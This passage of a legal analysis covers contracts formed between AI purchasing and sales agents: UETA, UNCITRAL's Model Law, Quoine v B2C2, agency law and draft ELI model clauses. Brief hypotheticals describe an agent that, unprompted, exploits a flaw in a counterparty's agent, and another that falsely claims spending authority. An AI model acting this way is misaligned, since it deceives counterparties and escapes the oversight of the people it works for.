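Some recent statutes address part of the same issue. The Mauritian act recognizes contracts between automated systems but has no equivalent of Article 7, and it takes effect only when the government proclaims a date. The Marshall Islands' *Electronic Transactions Act 2025* attributes a message to a company if the message came from a system "programmed by, or on behalf of," the company to operate automatically. This wording fits software that a company wrote or commissioned better than it fits a finished agent that the pump maker subscribes to and that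 a provider trained for thousands of customers, although a court could say that the pump maker programmed the agent by writing its mandate.

Kern's *From Code to Consent* argues that these differences between national laws hinder the use of AI in cross-border supply chains, and that UNCITRAL's earlier texts do not deal adequately with AI's autonomy. UNCITRAL's Model Law may reach some countries indirectly, through the Commonwealth Secretariat's 2025 model law on digital trade. The Commonwealth text authorizes automated contracting systems, according to a summary in the digital library of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* says the text aims to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the Model Law.

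### Getting out of the deal

The special rules on errors mostly protect humans. Section 10(2) of UETA covers an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 10. The individual can avoid the effect of the error if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must also promptly report the error, follow reasonable instructions about returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The Mauritian act has a similar rule.

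When both sides use agents, no individual makes an error of this kind, so section 10(2) does not apply. Section 10(1) could apply to an error in transmission if the companies had agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one of them followed it. Otherwise, their contract and the general law of mistake govern under section 10(3). In most of the United States, a company can escape a contract because of its own mistake if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, had a material effect on the exchange, and was not a risk the company had taken on. In addition, either the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

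Consumers have more ways to get out of a contract than companies do. In the European Union, someone who buys goods online can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, so a consumer can usually return the wrong headphones even if an AI assistant chose them. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* (2025), which is a proposal and not law, would add rules for the assistants. The rules cover how businesses must design and supply assistants, how the law should regulate the resulting contracts, and when suppliers are liable to third parties. The obligations vary with the size of the business. The rules would place some of the responsibility on the assistant's supplier, whereas a company that buys fittings through an agent has to negotiate for that kind of protection itself.

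Article 8 of the Model Law is an optional rule for unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a company may not rely on an action of the other side's agent if two conditions hold:

- The company that used the agent could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The company relying on the action knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the other company did not expect it.

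Suppose a software fault moves a decimal point, and the sales agent offers fittings at 30 cents instead of $3. The purchasing agent orders 6,000 of them for $1,800. If the supplier had no reason to expect the fault, it can probably get out of the deal under Article 8, because any buyer of brass fittings should know that 30 cents is wrong. It would be much less likely to get out if the sales agent had offered $1.90, which could pass for a clearance price.

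The pump maker could not use Article 8 to get out of the surplus order caused by its provider's faulty update, because the supplier had no way to tell that anything was wrong.

Article 8 applies only to actions that an agent's user could not reasonably have expected, and this requirement may become a serious obstacle as companies learn more about their agents. UNCITRAL describes unpredictability as a distinguishing feature of AI systems, so a supplier could argue that a company using one should expect the occasional strange order. If a court accepted that argument, Article 8 would hardly ever apply to the systems it was mainly written for. A court could avoid this by asking whether the company should have expected this type of action, not just some kind of error. One suggestion during the drafting was to describe an unexpected action as an outcome that would have led the company to refuse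 the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms.

It is also unclear what it means for a company to know something when only its agent read the messages. UNCITRAL's working group considered a general rule on a party's state of mind, and one proposal was to infer it from how the party designed the system and the circumstances in which the party deployed it. The commission eventually left the question to judges, and one court had already tried to answer it.

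### Quoine v. B2C2

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is the leading case on mistakes in trades between computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also a market-maker on it, meaning that its own software kept posting offers to buy and sell. B2C2 was a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had designed its software. Boonen had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for 1 ether, which the software would use if it lacked enough market data to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin for 1 ether.

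In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but did not update all the systems that depended on them. Its market-making program lost access to outside prices and stopped posting new offers. B2C2's software then had too little data and offered ether at the fallback price. Quoine's software calculated that some other customers, who had borrowed to trade, no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price still available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that had been worth about 12 bitcoin.

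Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine argued that the contracts between B2C2 and the other customers were invalid because those customers had made a fundamental mistake about the price.

Under Singapore's common law, one side's mistake about a term makes a contract void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. Courts can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known and acted unconscionably. No human on either side had known of the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

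Four of the five judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. The programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so Boonen had in effect decided in advance what B2C2 would do. The majority asked whether he had written the program knowing that someone would accept such an offer only by mistake, and whether he had meant to take advantage of this. They considered the whole period from the programming to the moment of contract, so a programmer who discovered a fault in between could not ignore it. They found that Boonen had no such knowledge or intention. They also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, and B2C2 won on the contract claim.

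The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought it made little sense to ask what anyone knew at a time when nobody was thinking about these trades. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades. A price 250 times the market rate could only have come from a serious fault, so he would have let Quoine reverse them.

There is a good argument for the majority's approach. Traders need to know that a completed trade is final, and Boonen had taken a sensible precaution against the kind of failure Quoine caused. Under Mance's approach, a court has to decide after the trade which prices are absurd, and that gets difficult when the price is 3 times the market rate rather than 250 times.

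But the majority's test is hard to apply to an agent that forms its strategy while running. Boonen typed in the number 10, so a court could ask him why. Nobody at the pump maker or its provider chooses how the purchasing agent will respond to an offer of 30-cent fittings. The provider trained the model long before this supplier existed, and the purchasing manager wrote a mandate to get the lowest price. Both could truthfully testify that they had never considered such an offer.

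The agent may still take advantage of the error. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which an agent finds a flaw in the other side's agent and builds its strategy around it, without anyone telling it to. If only human knowledge counts, the pump maker could keep the gains from such a strategy as long as none of its employees found out, which would give it a reason not to read the logs. A human buyer who knowingly exploited the same flaw would put the contract at risk.

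A court could instead look at the information the agent had. If its log contains the sentence "the seller has probably misplaced a decimal point, accept quickly", that is strong evidence that the pump maker had the information it needed. The absence of such a sentence is weaker evidence that the pump maker lacked that information, because an agent can act on an error without writing anything down. Simon Thorley, the trial judge in *Quoine*, emphasized that the programs in that case were deterministic and left more autonomous systems for later cases.

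Mance's test works better for the decimal-point error, since a judge only has to ask how 30-cent fittings would look to someone in the trade. Under Article 8, a judge would reach much the same result by asking what a company could reasonably be expected to have known. An objective test seems preferable for AI agents, even though it makes some trades less certain.

### Tool or agent in the legal sense

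In law, an agent is a person, such as a salesperson or a broker, who has agreed to act for another, the principal. An AI agent is not a legal agent under current law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. UNCITRAL likewise calls automated systems tools with no independent will. Some lawyers would still apply the rules of agency to AI agents by analogy.

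The tool approach treats a message from the pump maker's system as the pump maker's own, like a faxed order, so the supplier does not need to check what the agent's mandate allows. The pump maker chose the software, can test and restrict it, and profits when it works. If the pump maker could cancel whenever its agent exceeded a secret limit, it could use that limit to escape bad deals while keeping good ones. The supplier would then have to demand human confirmation of every order, which would defeat the purpose of using agents.

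The tool approach is weak because it doesn't account for the agent's mandate. A faxed order contains whatever the buyer typed, but an AI agent, like a human buyer, works from instructions that leave it room to choose. Lawyers have long dealt with people who exceed such instructions, and agency law distinguishes two kinds of authority.

Actual authority is what the principal has permitted the agent to do. If the mandate allows orders up to $20,000, the agent has actual authority for an $18,000 order. Apparent authority exists when the principal's own words or conduct reasonably lead the other side to believe that the agent has authority. If the pump maker has paid for six $18,000 orders without complaint, the supplier can normally rely on the seventh, even if the pump maker has secretly forbidden it. But the supplier cannot rely on the seventh order if the pump maker has told it that the agent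 may spend no more than $10,000.

Agency law also addresses the problem in *Quoine* by generally treating what an agent learns in doing its job as known to the principal. By analogy, the pump maker would count as knowing what its purchasing agent had read, including the 30-cent price and any earlier quotes at $3. A company that keeps the goods after learning that its agent exceeded its authority usually ratifies the deal and has to pay.

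The analogy fails when a deal is outside both kinds of authority. A human agent who wrongly claims authority is generally liable to the other side for the resulting loss. An AI agent has no money, so the supplier would bear the loss unless it had a claim against the pump maker on some other ground.

It can also be hard to say what the principal communicated. Suppose the purchasing agent writes "I have authority to spend $20,000" and this is false. In agency law, an agent cannot create apparent authority by claiming to have it, because the other party's belief that the agent has authority must come from something the principal said or did. Under the tool approach, the claim is the pump maker's own statement, so the supplier may rely on it. The tool approach seems right here, because the supplier cannot check every message with the principal, and only the pump maker can stop its software from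 making such claims.

The two approaches give the same result for most orders, because the pump maker has put its agent in a position to order and the supplier has no reason for doubt. Courts could treat the agent's messages as the company's own but borrow one limit from apparent authority. The other side could not rely on an order that it should know the company has not authorized. This would protect an innocent supplier but not one that ignores a clear warning, and courts would not have to treat the agent as a legal person.

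### A limit that changed in the middle of a negotiation

An example from Reid and colleagues is a good test of these rules. In it, an agent checks its limit only at the start and misses a cut from $20,000 to $10,000. Suppose the buyer is the pump maker and the agent agrees to buy 6,000 fittings at $3 each, or $18,000 in total. The fittings are useful and the price is normal. The supplier has filled orders of this size before and has never seen either limit.

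Under UETA, the two agents formed a contract and the order was the pump maker's act. The rule for individuals does not apply, and the law of mistake is unlikely to help the pump maker because the supplier had no reason to know anything was wrong. The Model Law gives the same result. Article 7 attributes the order to the pump maker even though it was unexpected, and Article 8 does not release the pump maker because the supplier could not have known about the new limit.

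The *Quoine* majority would also hold the pump maker to the deal, because nobody at the supplier knew of a mistake and the agent's outdated limit was not a term of the contract. Mance would probably agree this time, since a trader who looked at the order afterwards would see nothing odd about it.

Under agency law, a principal's withdrawal of authority takes effect once the agent has notice of it. A human buyer who ignored an email about the new limit would normally have notice. A court might say the same of software that failed to read the limit in the company's own system, in which case the agent had no actual authority for the order. The deal still binds the pump maker, because the agent had apparent authority. The pump maker had paid for similar orders and had not told the supplier about the new limit.

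The pump maker may owe less than the full $18,000. If it cancels before delivery and the supplier resells the fittings at $2.80 each, the supplier's basic claim under American sales law is for the $1,200 difference plus the costs of reselling. The supplier could claim more if it had enough stock to serve both customers, because the cancellation would then have lost it a sale.

In a variation of this case with one fact changed, the pump maker publishes its agent's current limit on the marketplace, where sales agents are supposed to check it before closing a deal. An hour before the deal, the published limit fell to $10,000. The supplier's agent had also checked only once, at the start.

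| Rule | Supplier could not see the limit | Supplier's agent should have seen the new limit |
|---|---|---|
| UETA and US mistake law | The deal stands | The pump maker may escape, if a court accepts the outdated limit as a mistake about a basic assumption |
| Model Law without Article 8 | The deal stands | Depends on the country's own law of mistake |
| Model Law with Article 8 | The deal stands | The pump maker escapes only if it could not reasonably have expected its agent to use the old limit |
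| *Quoine*, majority | The deal stands | The deal probably stands, because nobody at the supplier knew and the limit was not a term |
| *Quoine*, dissent | The deal probably stands | Uncertain, because the order itself still looks normal |
| Agency law by analogy | The deal stands, through apparent authority | The pump maker probably escapes, unless it keeps the fittings |

The pump maker may still lose under Article 8, even though the supplier should now have known about the limit. The pump maker used an agent that read the limit only once. If the provider's manual explained this, the pump maker could reasonably have expected what happened. If the manual promised that changes to the limit would take effect immediately, the pump maker has a much better case. UNCITRAL says information about a system's design may be relevant, but recognizes that the company using the system might not readily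 understand it.

Agency law reaches a more sensible result here. Once the pump maker had announced the limit where the supplier had to look, the supplier could no longer reasonably believe that the agent had authority to spend $18,000. The pump maker was careless as well, but the supplier could have stopped the deal before spending anything on it. But a court would have to be willing to use agency law by analogy, and a company should not count on that.

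Both versions of the dispute have the same simple remedy. The software that blocks orders outside the mandate can read the current limit immediately before each acceptance goes out. Until the pump maker has confirmed that its software does this, the purchasing manager should pause the agent before changing its limit and notify any supplier the agent is negotiating with.

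## Allocating responsibility in the contract between the organizations

The default rules on deals made by agents differ between countries, and judges have hardly applied them to AI agents yet. Two companies that trade regularly can settle much of this uncertainty in advance with a framework agreement, a contract that sets the rules for their later transactions.

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), is a draft set of clauses for such agreements. The European Law Institute, a non-profit body that proposes improvements to European law, is developing the clauses with UNCITRAL so that companies can apply the Model Law's rules by contract even where no legislature has enacted them. Companies can adopt any or all of the clauses, some of which come in several versions that divide the risk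 differently.

Version 7, dated May 28, 2026, appears to be the latest. It is a working draft that the institute's governing bodies have not approved, so a company that copies the clauses now should expect the wording to change. The council backed the project by 28 votes with two abstentions, though two participants raised concerns about the timeline, according to the European Law Institute's *Draft Minutes of the ELI Council Meeting* (2025). The project runs until March 2027 and will also cover consumer contracts, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

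### Which agents may make deals

The draft applies to any computer system that can take steps in contracting without a person's review. Its definition comes from the Model Law, which UNCITRAL (2024) wrote for both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, so it covers a fixed pricing formula as well as an AI agent. The companies can choose which systems are eligible by listing them by name, setting technical specifications, setting functional requirements, or accepting any system suitable for making or performing a contract.

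A list of agents gives the companies the most control over which agents they deal with, but if a large buyer writes it, the buyer in effect chooses its suppliers' software. Lists also go out of date. If the provider of a supplier's sales agent replaces the underlying model, the companies may disagree about whether it is still the agent they listed. They should therefore record version numbers and promise to report changes.

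The contract might set technical specifications, such as a message format, and functional requirements, such as that an agent reject orders above a set quantity. The supplier can then change providers without reopening the agreement, but somebody has to test whether the new agent complies. Accepting any suitable system is the cheapest choice and favours a company that changes its software often, but the other side has to deal with agents it knows nothing about.

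The companies also need to decide what the agents may do. The draft's standard wording covers placing orders, giving notices, and modifying and ending contracts. UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law also includes starting a dispute. The pump maker may be willing to let its agent buy fittings but not end the relationship with its supplier.

Each company warrants that its system is eligible. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner offer three consequences for using an ineligible one:

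- The agreement does not cover what the system does, so ordinary law decides. This is the weakest protection for the other company, which loses the certainty it negotiated for.
- The company using the system is in breach. The other company can seek the usual remedies, but if the unapproved agent traded at normal prices, there may be no loss to claim.
- The system's actions bind the company that used it, and that company must also cover the other side's losses. The companies can add that it may not escape a deal by calling the outcome unexpected.

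The last version, with the addition, seems best for most companies. Otherwise a supplier could save money by switching to an unapproved agent and still ask to be excused when that agent made a strange deal.

The companies can also write limits on deals into the agreement, such as a maximum discount. Each company then has to set its agent to follow those limits and warrants that it has done so. The warranty helps the company that receives it, which usually doesn't have to prove carelessness to claim damages. Giving the warranty is harder for a small company whose ready-made agent has few settings, and the clause is pointless if none of those settings match the agreement.

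Finally, each company promises not to contest a deal solely because no authorized human supervised the agent. This favours whichever company wants to keep the deal. The other company gives up little, because it can still object on grounds such as fraud or mistake. The clause adds least where a statute like UETA already contains the same rule. It also cannot make a contract valid if the applicable law requires a human signature.

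### A price that is wrong by a factor of ten

Suppose the supplier also makes brass valves with a list price of $120, and its sales agent sells 1,000 of them to the pump maker's agent at $12 each. The order comes to $12,000 instead of $120,000. If the deal stands, the supplier bears the $108,000 difference. If the deal is canceled, the pump maker loses the bargain but is no worse off than if the sales agent had quoted the right price.

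The draft's attribution clause starts from the rule that a company bears the legal effects of what its own agent does, so here the supplier bears them. This fits the tool approach. Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Deborah DeMott, who led the work on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, defends this approach for AI agents in a forthcoming article.

The draft then has four options for unexpected outcomes. Assume for now that the $12 price counts as one.

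Option A strongly favours the company whose agent made the error, here the supplier. It releases the supplier automatically, with no notice requirement or deadline, so the supplier could ship the valves, find the error in an audit three months later and still deny that the deal bound it. By then the pump maker may have built the valves into pumps and priced the pumps accordingly.

Under option B, the deal binds the supplier at first, but the supplier can object that it could not reasonably have expected the action. It has to notify the pump maker promptly, and the two companies review what happened. They may then agree to cancel, but if the pump maker refuses, the draft has no further step. A pump maker that values the relationship might give up the bargain, but one that is short of cash probably would not.

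The supplier could still rely on the law of mistake, because the draft doesn't exclude it. A buyer that knows the list price should suspect an error at a 90% discount. But a judge would then have to decide the legal questions that the companies wanted the agreement to settle.

Option C releases the supplier but requires it to give prompt notice that it does not wish to be bound. The supplier can instead give prompt notice that it wants to keep the deal. No supplier would keep this one, but if its agent had unexpectedly bought ten tonnes of brass, the supplier could watch the market for a day before deciding, and the seller would have no such choice. Option C is also unclear about what happens if the supplier stays silent, because the draft requires notice but does not make the deal binding if the supplier fails to give it.

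Option D fills that gap. The supplier escapes if it gives prompt notice, and otherwise the deal binds it.

| Option | Supplier gives notice on Monday morning | Supplier notices only after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A: automatic release | The deal falls and the pump maker loses the bargain | The same, since no notice is necessary |
| B: release by agreement | The supplier bears the $108,000 unless the pump maker agrees to cancel | The supplier bears the $108,000, unless the pump maker is generous |
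| C: notice, with a choice to accept | The deal falls | Unclear, because the draft attaches no consequence to late notice |
| D: notice or the deal stands | The deal falls | The supplier bears the $108,000 |

For companies of similar strength, option D is probably the fairest. It lets the supplier correct an obvious error, and the pump maker soon knows whether it can count on the valves. The companies should replace "promptly" with a deadline, such as the end of the next working day, and count the time from when the agents close the deal. If the time started only when a person at the supplier discovered the error, a supplier that never checks its orders could take as long as it wanted.

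### How the definition changes the result

So far the $12 price has counted as an unexpected outcome, but this depends on the definition, which Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner describe as one of the most challenging parts of automated contracting. On a broad view, it covers any serious malfunction, error or outside interference. On the narrowest view, it covers only surprises that come from a system's ability to learn, and not defects or errors at all. The draft has three definitions to choose from:

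- **The contractual test:** the action falls outside the limits or purposes written into the agreement.
- **The reasonable-expectation test:** the action was not one that the parties could reasonably expect, given the type of system and what the agreement allows it to do.
- **The settings test:** the action departs from the limits or objectives that the agent's user set in accordance with the agreement.

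The cause of the error now matters. In the first version, the agreement allows discounts of up to 20%, which makes $96 the lowest permitted price, and the supplier has set a floor of $100 in its agent, but a software fault drops a digit. In the second, the agent works correctly, but an employee has typed a floor of $10 instead of $100. In the third, the agreement doesn't limit discounts, and the supplier has set no floor and has told its agent to clear the supplier's stock by the end of the month.

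| Cause of the $12 price | Contractual test | Reasonable-expectation test | Settings test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software fault, with the right floor | Unexpected | Unexpected | Unexpected |
| An employee typed the wrong floor | Unexpected | Probably unexpected | Probably not unexpected, because the agent obeyed its settings |
| No limit, and an order to clear stock | Not unexpected | Uncertain | Not unexpected |

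If the price does not count as unexpected, the supplier bears the $108,000 under options A, C and D, no matter how quickly it gives notice. Option B has its own test of what the company using the agent could reasonably expect, so companies that choose it can leave out the definition.

The contractual test is the easiest for both sides to check, since both have the agreement. But it only helps companies that put specific figures in the agreement. An agreement that lets the agents trade "catalogue goods at market prices" leaves room for a long argument, and one without price limits gives the supplier no protection here.

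The reasonable-expectation test covers situations the drafters did not anticipate, but it favours whichever company can better afford to argue about what was reasonable. It also shares the weakness of Article 8 of the Model Law, since a court might expect a company to foresee odd behaviour from any AI system.

The settings test depends on evidence that only the agent's user has. The supplier could claim after the sale that its floor had been $100 all along, and the pump maker couldn't check. A pump maker that accepts the test should insist on dated records of the settings. The test also doesn't work if the supplier uses a ready-made agent whose limits it can't change.

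In the version with the mistyped floor, the contractual test releases the supplier from the sale even though its employee caused the error. But the supplier has broken its warranty about the settings, so the pump maker may have a claim, though probably a small one. Damages normally put a company where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise, and with the right floor the agent would never have offered $12. The pump maker could claim the cost of a truck it had booked to collect the valves, but not the $108,000.

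### What the companies have to add

The model clauses are not a complete agreement. Even with option D, the companies have to work out how to undo a deal. For example, if the pump maker has already built 300 of the valves into pumps, the companies have to decide how much it pays for those and who pays to return the rest.

A cancellation window can prevent most of these disputes. For example, the contract might let either company cancel an agent's order within four working hours, without giving a reason. The supplier's staff would have until about noon on Monday to find the $12 price, and nobody would have to decide whether it was unexpected. But if the price of brass fell during those four hours, the pump maker could cancel its order and buy again for less. A small cancellation fee or a monthly limit on cancellations would discourage this.

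Catching the error before the agents close the deal is even better. The agreement could suspend any order priced more than 30% above or below the list price until a named employee at each company confirms it. Other orders would go through as quickly as before.

The next addition is a clause that keeps the agents from changing the agreement. In the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, the association's president, Bridget McCormack, describes a scenario that she and the contracts scholar David Hoffman invented. A manufacturer's misconfigured purchasing agent accepts an indemnity clause that requires the manufacturer to cover the supplier's losses from any outsider's claim, even one that the supplier's own conduct caused. The agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend.

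On Monday the manufacturer starts accepting goods and paying invoices. McCormack argues that by the time anyone notices the clause, the manufacturer has ratified most of the deals. The manufacturer could dispute this, because ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts and no human there had read the clause, but it would have to do so for many separate deals. A framework agreement can provide that its terms on indemnities, liability and disputes override anything the agents exchange, and that only named employees can change them.

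The draft contains only one indemnity, in the option on ineligible systems. The pump maker and the supplier might each agree to cover the costs that their own agent's false statements or security failures cause the other. This arrangement favours the company with the more reliable agent, even though it sounds even-handed, and it is worth little if the company that owes the money cannot pay.

Most commercial contracts also cap liability, and a cap can undo the attribution clause by accident. Suppose the $12 sale binds the supplier, but the agreement caps damages at the price of the order, which is $12,000. The supplier could refuse to deliver. The pump maker would have to buy the valves elsewhere for $120,000 and would have a loss of $108,000, of which it could recover only $12,000. The supplier would come out $96,000 better than if it had kept its promise. German law does not let a company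 exclude liability for a deliberate breach in advance, but elsewhere the result may depend on the wording. The companies should exempt refusals to deliver from the cap. (If other companies take part in the order, the caps in their contracts may not match this one.)

The agreement also needs to define the data fields the agents exchange. In the earlier example, the truck was overloaded because "weight" had two meanings. An annex can define every field, including the currency of a price, whether it is per piece or per box, and whether a weight refers to one pallet or the whole load. These definitions would prevent errors that no attribution clause handles well, because each agent behaves as its own company intended.

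A dispute clause should name the applicable law and the court or arbitrator. The decision-maker's technical skill matters more than usual, since the decision may depend on whether an agent followed its settings. The arbitration provider JAMS published rules for disputes about AI systems in 2024. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) reads them as a response to the need for security and technical expertise, because most arbitrators have little experience in the area. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes* (2026) announced a specialist panel for related disputes.

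Full arbitration would cost much of the $108,000 in dispute. The companies could have two named managers try to settle the dispute within a couple of days, then let one technical expert decide any question about prices or quantities, and leave the rest to arbitration. Both companies should preserve their agents' logs from the moment either gives notice.

### Terms that a platform operator writes

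A platform operator can put the same clauses into its terms for users. Each user accepts them when it joins, and they govern what users' agents do with each other, but not deals between a user and the operator. A pump maker with 40 suppliers on one marketplace needs one set of terms instead of 40 agreements, and a new supplier's agent can start trading the day the supplier joins.

In exchange, the users lose most of their say over the options. The pump maker and the supplier can adapt a two-party agreement to brass valves, with a price list and a sensible limit on discounts. An operator has to write rules for all its users, so it is more likely to choose a general standard of reasonableness or to hold users to every deal. Its interests can also differ from theirs. Quoine, for example, wrote the rule against reversing trades on its exchange and also traded there. Operators of busy marketplaces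 have good reason to want trades to be final, but users bear the loss when an agent leaves out a digit.

If the operator supplies one agent for both buyers and sellers, both companies "use" the system, so the attribution rule needs some interpretation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner would ask whether the action was one that a buyer or a seller takes. Offering valves at $12 is a seller's action, so the supplier bears its effects. The settings test may not help if users cannot change the agent's limits. The clauses only divide losses between users, so a supplier that wants the operator to pay for a defect in the shared agent has to find that right elsewhere in its contract.

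Platform terms can be much easier to enforce. The operator can withhold a payment or suspend an agent, while the parties to an ordinary agreement have to persuade each other or go to court. However, each user has a contract only with the operator. In some legal systems this could prevent the pump maker from relying on the terms against the supplier, so the terms should state that users can enforce them against each other.

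Card networks allocate responsibility at scale through rules that bind shops and cardholders who have never met, including a procedure for reversing payments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the merchant ultimately bears the loss from a disputed payment unless it can produce enough evidence that the transaction was properly authorized and authenticated. It is unclear what evidence would be enough when an agent made the payment. The firm expects merchants without reliable proof to keep using fraud controls that block agents.

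No equivalent international rules cover the private law of platforms. UNCITRAL (2026) has started exploratory work on the subject, with panels on online marketplaces and supply-chain platforms.

### How an agent finds the terms and records them

A company's terms are of little use if the other side's agent cannot find them, or if nobody can later show which version applied. The Legal Context Protocol, launched on June 24, 2026, addresses both problems. The American Arbitration Association, a century-old non-profit that administers disputes, maintains it with the blockchain company Integra Ledger. Google, IBM and Wayfair are among the founding contributors.

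*The Standard*, a pre-launch draft of the Legal Context Protocol's specification, requires a company to put a small file at a fixed address on its website. The file needs only one entry, a link to the legal terms. The terms must be a separate file that an agent can download, not a section of a web page, so that everyone can refer to exactly the same document.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a process in which the purchasing agent retrieves the terms before committing and calculates their cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a comma. The agent then compares this fingerprint with the one the seller quoted. If they match and the agent accepts the terms, the transaction goes ahead with the fingerprint included in the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either company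 can recalculate the fingerprint from its own copy, so neither has to trust the other's records.

The Legal Context Protocol's draft divides this into four levels, and companies can choose one according to the stakes. At the first level, an agent can find the terms, and going ahead counts as implied consent. The second level adds the fingerprint, and the third adds the buyer's digital signature. At the fourth, the file also points to a dispute procedure and can connect to services such as escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the seller delivers.

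According to the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, the lowest level leaves no proof of which terms were in force, which favours the company with better records, typically the larger one. The fingerprint corrects this but does not show that the buyer explicitly agreed, whereas a signature does. None of the levels proves that the agent had authority to accept. The Legal Context Protocol also acknowledges that no binding court decision has settled whether an agent accepts terms on its company's behalf merely by going ahead with a transaction.

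For the $12 valves, the protocol could prove that the companies traded under option D with a one-day deadline, but not whether the price was unexpected or the supplier gave notice in time. The American Arbitration Association states that the protocol does not make an agreement enforceable and leaves the choice of terms to the companies. McCormack adds that it does not address models' mistakes or agents that wrongly assume they have authority. A dispute clause is optional, although the association offers dispute services and presumably wants more contracts to include one.

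Accounts differ on whether the protocol can stop a deal. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (September 2026) reports that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off, but the association's launch page describes an audit trail that does not slow or block a transaction. Perhaps the buyer's own software halts these purchases, since the draft specification mentions a policy in which the buyer records what its agent may accept. A company that wants human approval for large orders should check that its own system enforces this.

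### Whether a contract is enough

One view is that companies need little more than contracts to allocate responsibility. They know their own trade, can change a contract faster than a legislature can change a statute, and can choose different rules for valves and for freight. European companies and lawyers appear somewhat sympathetic to this view. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission eyes expert group for model terms in AI-powered contracts*, reported broad support for non-binding measures and a call for caution before any new binding rules. This view faces three serious objections.

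Companies that have never dealt with each other have no framework agreement. The supplier's agent may find a freight broker through a public directory and book a truck within seconds, leaving no time for lawyers to negotiate one. But such companies often deal under rules set by a third party. FBT Gibbons' *Agentic Commerce Series* (2026) argues that the most important rules for agents' purchases may already exist in the payment networks' rulebooks. The supplier can also tell its agent to deal only with companies that publish their terms, and to reject terms that lack a cancellation window.

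That reply works better for card payments than for freight, because a payment network can reverse a charge but cannot decide who should have checked the weight of a load. The broker also writes the terms it publishes, and the supplier's agent may have to accept them as they are. If the model clauses become widely known, two agents could adopt a standard package by naming it, as traders now adopt standard delivery terms with a three-letter code. Until then, most deals between strangers will depend on the statutory defaults and general contract law.

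Weaker companies have a different problem, which is that they can't negotiate the agreements they are given. A retailer can announce its own rule, as Target did when it decided to treat an agent's choices as the customer's own, according to PYMNTS. A large manufacturer could do the same to a supplier with 12 employees. Model terms help somewhat, because the supplier can see what a neutral drafter considers normal and point to it without paying a lawyer.

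But the stronger side can still choose the options in the institute's draft that favor it. A large buyer with a reliable agent could pick option B, under which the supplier is bound by an error unless the buyer agrees to release it, and still truthfully say that it used the institute's terms. The same rule would apply to both companies, but the one whose agent made more errors would lose more under it. The institute could make this harder by recommending one package of terms for companies of unequal bargaining power. Courts in some countries can also help. German courts, for example, can strike down standard terms between businesses that unreasonably disadvantage the other side.

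The European Commission is working on the same problem, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported that its options have included putting the UN model law into EU law or relying on recommendations and voluntary contract terms. The European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* describes an expert group that began work in July 2026 and is helping to write the Commission's own model terms, along with guidance on choosing a contracting system. The wider project aims to reduce the risks for small and medium-sized companies, but only mandatory law can stop a large buyer from rejecting fair voluntary terms and insisting on its own.

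The remaining objection is that a contract binds only its parties, as Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner note of their attribution clause. If the pump maker and the supplier agree that the supplier is responsible for its agent's actions, their agreement does not oblige the agent's provider to pay the supplier anything. It also does not limit the claims of a motorist whose car the truck has hit.

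The companies can reduce the first of these gaps by signing more contracts. The supplier can ask its provider for a matching promise to cover losses from defects, and both companies can require the freight broker to accept their definitions before its agent takes a booking. They can also agree which of them will reimburse the other for compensation paid to outsiders. This may save them a second lawsuit, but an injured outsider's rights still come from the general law, and reimbursement depends on whether the other company has enough money or insurance to pay.

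## Responsibility along a chain of services from several companies

A framework agreement covers the two companies that signed it, but either company's agent may bring in others. Suppose the pump maker needs brass for pumps that carry drinking water, and its purchasing agent engages a sourcing firm's agent to find a supplier. The sourcing firm's agent has dozens of material certificates to compare, so it engages a document firm's agent to put their figures in a table. One certificate lists a lead content of 2.5%, but the document firm's agent enters 0.25%, the American limit for such parts. The sourcing firm recommends that supplier, and the pump maker builds 2,000 pumps before anyone tests the metal. Replacing the parts costs $200 a pump, or $400,000 in total.

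The pump maker has a contract with the sourcing firm, which has one with the document firm. The pump maker has no contract with the document firm and may not know it exists. Companies have long used subcontractors, but usually a person chose them and could name them. Here the sourcing firm's agent found the document firm in a directory, hired it in seconds, and may choose a different firm next week. Srinivasan points out that no human picks the combination of agents in such a case.

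### Why the first company may not see the third

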